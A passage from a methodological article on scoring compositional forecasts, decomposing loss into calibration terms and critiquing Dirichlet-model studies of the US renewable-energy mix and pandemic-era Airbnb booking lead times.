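An average loss combines the difficulty of the task with the forecaster's mistakes. Navas extends a standard way of separating them to compositions:

average loss = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the average loss from always forecasting the overall centre of the outcomes, so it is the same for every forecaster on the same dates. The other two terms depend on recalibration, which replaces each forecast with the centre of the outcomes that followed it. Discrimination is how much lower the average loss is with the recalibrated forecasts than with the overall centre. Miscalibration is how much the forecaster could reduce the average loss by recalibrating. For the squared Aitchison distance, miscalibration equals the average squared distance between the issued and recalibrated forecasts.

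Suppose solar produces 1 or 2 units of electricity in winter and 4 or 8 in summer for every 100 units from the other sources, and all four outcomes are equally common. Three forecasters all get the ratios among gas, nuclear and wind right, but they forecast solar differently. The first uses the higher figure for each season, the second uses the geometric mean for the season, and the third uses the geometric mean of all four outcomes all year.

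| Solar forecast (winter / summer) | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 8 | 0.450 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.180 |
| 1.41 / 5.66 | 0.450 | 0.360 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 2.83 / 2.83 | 0.450 | 0 | 0 | 0.450 |

For the forecaster who issues 2 and 8, half of the loss comes from miscalibration, and dividing every solar forecast by 1.41 would remove that half. The forecaster who issues 2.83 all year is perfectly calibrated but gives the same forecast in winter and summer, and no rescaling would reduce the loss.

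Real forecasts rarely repeat exactly, so evaluators have to group similar forecasts or regress outcomes on forecasts, and the split depends on how they do this. A simpler check is to average the forecaster's clr errors for each part over the dates and add up the squares of these averages. The sum can't exceed the miscalibration. In the example, both are 0.090.

Other losses don't split as neatly. For the squared Fisher–Rao distance, Navas can only bound the miscalibration in terms of the distance between the issued and recalibrated forecasts. For the squared Hellinger distance, miscalibration also depends on how concentrated the outcomes are, so two forecasters who need the same corrections can have different miscalibration.

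The evaluator should also find out which parts produce the gap between two forecasters. For the mean absolute error, this means subtracting one forecaster's error on each part from the other's. The table compares the Dirichlet model with repeating the latest mix, using Katz's errors for guests travelling to Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

| Origin of guests | Latest mix (points) | Dirichlet model (points) | Share of the total gap |
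|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.47 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Other | 1.57 | 1.13 | 25% |
| United States | 0.87 | 0.49 | 22% |
| Netherlands | 0.26 | 0.13 | 7% |
| Germany | 0.67 | 0.59 | 5% |
| France | 1.10 | 1.03 | 4% |
| Italy | 0.39 | 0.34 | 3% |
| Spain | 0.24 | 0.36 | −7% |

Katz highlights the improvements for the United States (44%) and the Netherlands (50%). But the Netherlands contributes only 7% of the gap, because its errors were already small, while Britain contributes 41%. The Dirichlet model's lead over SARIMA comes from even fewer parts. SARIMA has the lower error for five of the eight, but the Dirichlet model has the lower error overall because it does much better on Britain and the United States.

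With the squared Aitchison distance, the evaluator can average the squared log differences for each pair of parts over the dates, then subtract one forecaster's averages from the other's. For forecasts A and B, which cover a single date, the three pairs that include solar account for 102% of A's deficit against B. The share is above 100% because A is slightly better on the other three pairs. If a ranking depends on one part in this way, the user should check that the data for that part are reliable.

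### Twelve months of American renewable energy

Katz and Maierhofer's study of the American renewable-energy mix follows most of this procedure. The mix has seven parts: hydropower, geothermal, solar, wind, wood, waste and biofuels. The study uses monthly data from January 2010 to January 2025, with 61 forecast origins from January 2019 to January 2024 and 12 horizons.

The paper compares a Dirichlet model with a vector autoregression, which predicts each log-ratio from the recent values of all the log-ratios. Both models include seasonal terms. One naive forecast repeats last year's mix, and the other repeats the latest mix. The table shows average Aitchison distances divided by √7.

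| Months ahead | Latest mix | Last year's mix | Vector autoregression | Dirichlet model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.0821 | 0.0797 |
| 3 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.111 |
| 6 | 0.281 | 0.149 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 8 | 0.266 | 0.148 | 0.138 | 0.140 |
| 9 | 0.240 | 0.148 | 0.141 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.202 | 0.147 | 0.141 | 0.150 |
| 11 | 0.164 | 0.147 | 0.142 | 0.157 |
| 12 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.141 | 0.162 |

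At one month, the Dirichlet model is 30% better than repeating the latest mix and slightly better than the vector autoregression. Both models' scores correspond to one part being wrong by a factor of 1.26. The autoregression overtakes the Dirichlet model at month 7, and from month 10 the Dirichlet model also does worse than repeating last year's mix. At month 12 its factor is 1.59, against 1.50 for the autoregression and 1.53 for last year's mix.

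Averaging over all horizons would hide this. The Dirichlet model averages 0.129 and the naive forecast, last year's mix, averages 0.147, so the model would seem comfortably better.

The latest mix scores worst at six months, when it comes from the opposite season, and then improves. This forecast has no spread at any horizon, so the improvement cannot come from a collapsing spread, which is the explanation Katz and Maierhofer give. At twelve months, the latest mix and last year's mix are the same forecast, so both score 0.148.

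The paper describes the Dirichlet model's results more favourably than its table supports. According to the abstract, the model stays on par with the autoregression for eight months and "within 0.02 units afterward", which is nearly right, since the gap at month 12 is 0.021. The results section gives the autoregression's largest lead as "one-hundredth of an Aitchison unit", about half the actual figure. It also describes both naive forecasts as considerably worse, but repeating last year's mix beats the Dirichlet model from month 10. It does so even though, as the paper notes, it understates solar, which is growing.

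The Dirichlet model does better on the continuous ranked probability score, which evaluates the whole forecast distribution. At twelve months it scores 0.0084, against 0.0106 for the autoregression and 0.0120 for last year's mix. But the naive forecasts are single compositions with no spread, so their score is just the absolute error. If the errors of last year's mix were normally distributed around zero, adding the right amount of spread would divide its score by √2, to 0.0085, and the Dirichlet model's 30% advantage would almost disappear. In practice, the spread would have to be estimated from past errors, so the naive forecast would probably do a little worse than that.

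The scoring method might have affected the ranking. Each model was scored on the average of its simulated outcomes, which is the expected shares, but the forecast that minimises the expected squared Aitchison distance is the centre. This puts the Dirichlet model at a disadvantage against the naive forecasts, which have no distribution to average.

A rough calculation suggests that the effect is small. For a Dirichlet distribution around the average mix of 2010–2024, with a total of about 550 so that typical errors match the 0.162 at month 12, issuing the centre would lower the score by about 0.001. The model's 90% intervals contained 98.5% of the outcomes at that horizon, so its actual distribution was wider. Allowing for the extra width increases the reduction to about 0.004, well short of the 0.014 by which the model trails last year's mix. The effect is also unlikely to explain the autoregression's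 lead, because the autoregression's simulated outcomes were averaged in the same way.

Second, the authors average the distances without squaring them. They call the score a root-mean-square error, but the mean inside the root is over the seven parts, not over the dates. Months with very large errors therefore count for less than they would under the squared distance. This could have changed the ranking if one model had very large errors in a few months and another had moderate errors throughout. The scores for each origin, unlike the averages, would show whether it did.

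The paper doesn't test any of the differences in accuracy. Its 732 forecasts cover only 72 different months, from February 2019 to January 2025, and the twelve-month forecasts amount to about five separate years. The Dirichlet model's lead of 0.0024 at one month is small but easy to test, since one-month forecasts don't overlap. The gap at twelve months is much larger, at 0.021, but rests on much less evidence. A planner could reasonably use either model for next month's mix, but this evidence gives no reason to prefer the Dirichlet model's point forecast to last year's mix when forecasting a year ahead.

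### Booking lead times in the pandemic

*Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* uses undivided distances, and its two measures sometimes rank forecasts differently. Katz forecasts Airbnb booking lead times, split into ten parts, for four world regions. The pandemic shifted bookings sharply towards short lead times in March 2020. The fixed-effect model applies the whole shift at once, while the intervention model phases it in along a curve. Katz also runs both models on lengths of stay, split into seven parts, for three regions. The mean absolute errors below are in percentage points.

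| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Aitchison distance, fixed effect | Aitchison distance, intervention | Absolute error, fixed effect | Absolute error, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead times, 1 month ahead | 28 | 0.932 | 0.921 | 1.88 | 1.73 |
| Lead times, 3 months ahead | 20 | 0.910 | 0.947 | 2.05 | 1.84 |
| Lead times, 6 months ahead | 8 | 0.664 | 0.768 | 1.48 | 2.04 |
| Stay lengths, 1 month ahead | 21 | 0.212 | 0.247 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
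| Stay lengths, 3 months ahead | 21 | 0.336 | 0.342 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Stay lengths, 6 months ahead | 21 | 0.385 | 0.448 | 1.12 | 1.11 |

The lead-time errors are large. With ten parts, a distance of 0.92 corresponds to one part being wrong by a factor of exp(0.92 × √(10/9)), or about 2.6. For stay lengths one month ahead, the fixed-effect model's distance of 0.212 corresponds to a factor of only 1.26.

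For lead times three months ahead, the fixed-effect model has the lower Aitchison distance but the intervention model has the lower absolute error. The fixed-effect model puts about 10.3% of bookings in the wrong month and the intervention model 9.2%. The two measures also rank the models differently for stay lengths six months ahead, and for three of the regional results one month ahead: lead times in Asia-Pacific, and stay lengths in North America and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

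Katz says the fixed-effect model has better point accuracy for lead times at longer horizons, because by then the shift was largely complete. At three months, the model does better on the Aitchison distance but not on the absolute error. This is probably because the Aitchison distance gives rare long lead times as much weight as common short ones, but Katz doesn't break the errors down by part, so readers can't check. Katz calculates both scores from the expected shares, which aren't the best forecast for either measure, and neither score accounts for the order of the lead times.

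Even losses with the same target can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Navas, citing the economist Andrew Patton, says this can happen when a model is misspecified, when its parameters are estimated, or when neither forecaster has all the information the other has. Most real comparisons meet at least one of these conditions.

The gaps between the two models are also small compared with those between either of them and a poor model. One month ahead, a version with no adjustment for the pandemic has a distance of 1.209 and an absolute error of 2.30 points, and a version of the intervention model with 144 extra parameters has a distance of 1.461 and an absolute error of 2.89 points. The larger intervention model is worse than the simpler one on both measures at every horizon. Katz doesn't include a naive forecast. Repeating the latest mix would have been a useful benchmark, because it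 picks up a sudden shift after one month.

The fixed-effect model's lead-time distances are averaged over different months at each horizon, so their fall from 0.932 at one month to 0.664 at six months doesn't mean that distant months were easier to forecast. The data end in January 2021, so the one-month forecasts cover July 2020 to January 2021, the three-month forecasts start in September, and the six-month forecasts cover only December and January. A fair comparison of horizons would use December and January for all three.

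Katz reports no significance tests for these differences. The 20 three-month forecasts cover five consecutive months in four regions that the pandemic hit at the same time. If the regions moved together, there are only five separate dates, and even their three-month forecast periods overlap. If each month were an independent coin toss between two models, one of them would win all five with a probability of 1 in 16, or about 6%, so even a model that won every month would miss the usual 5% threshold.
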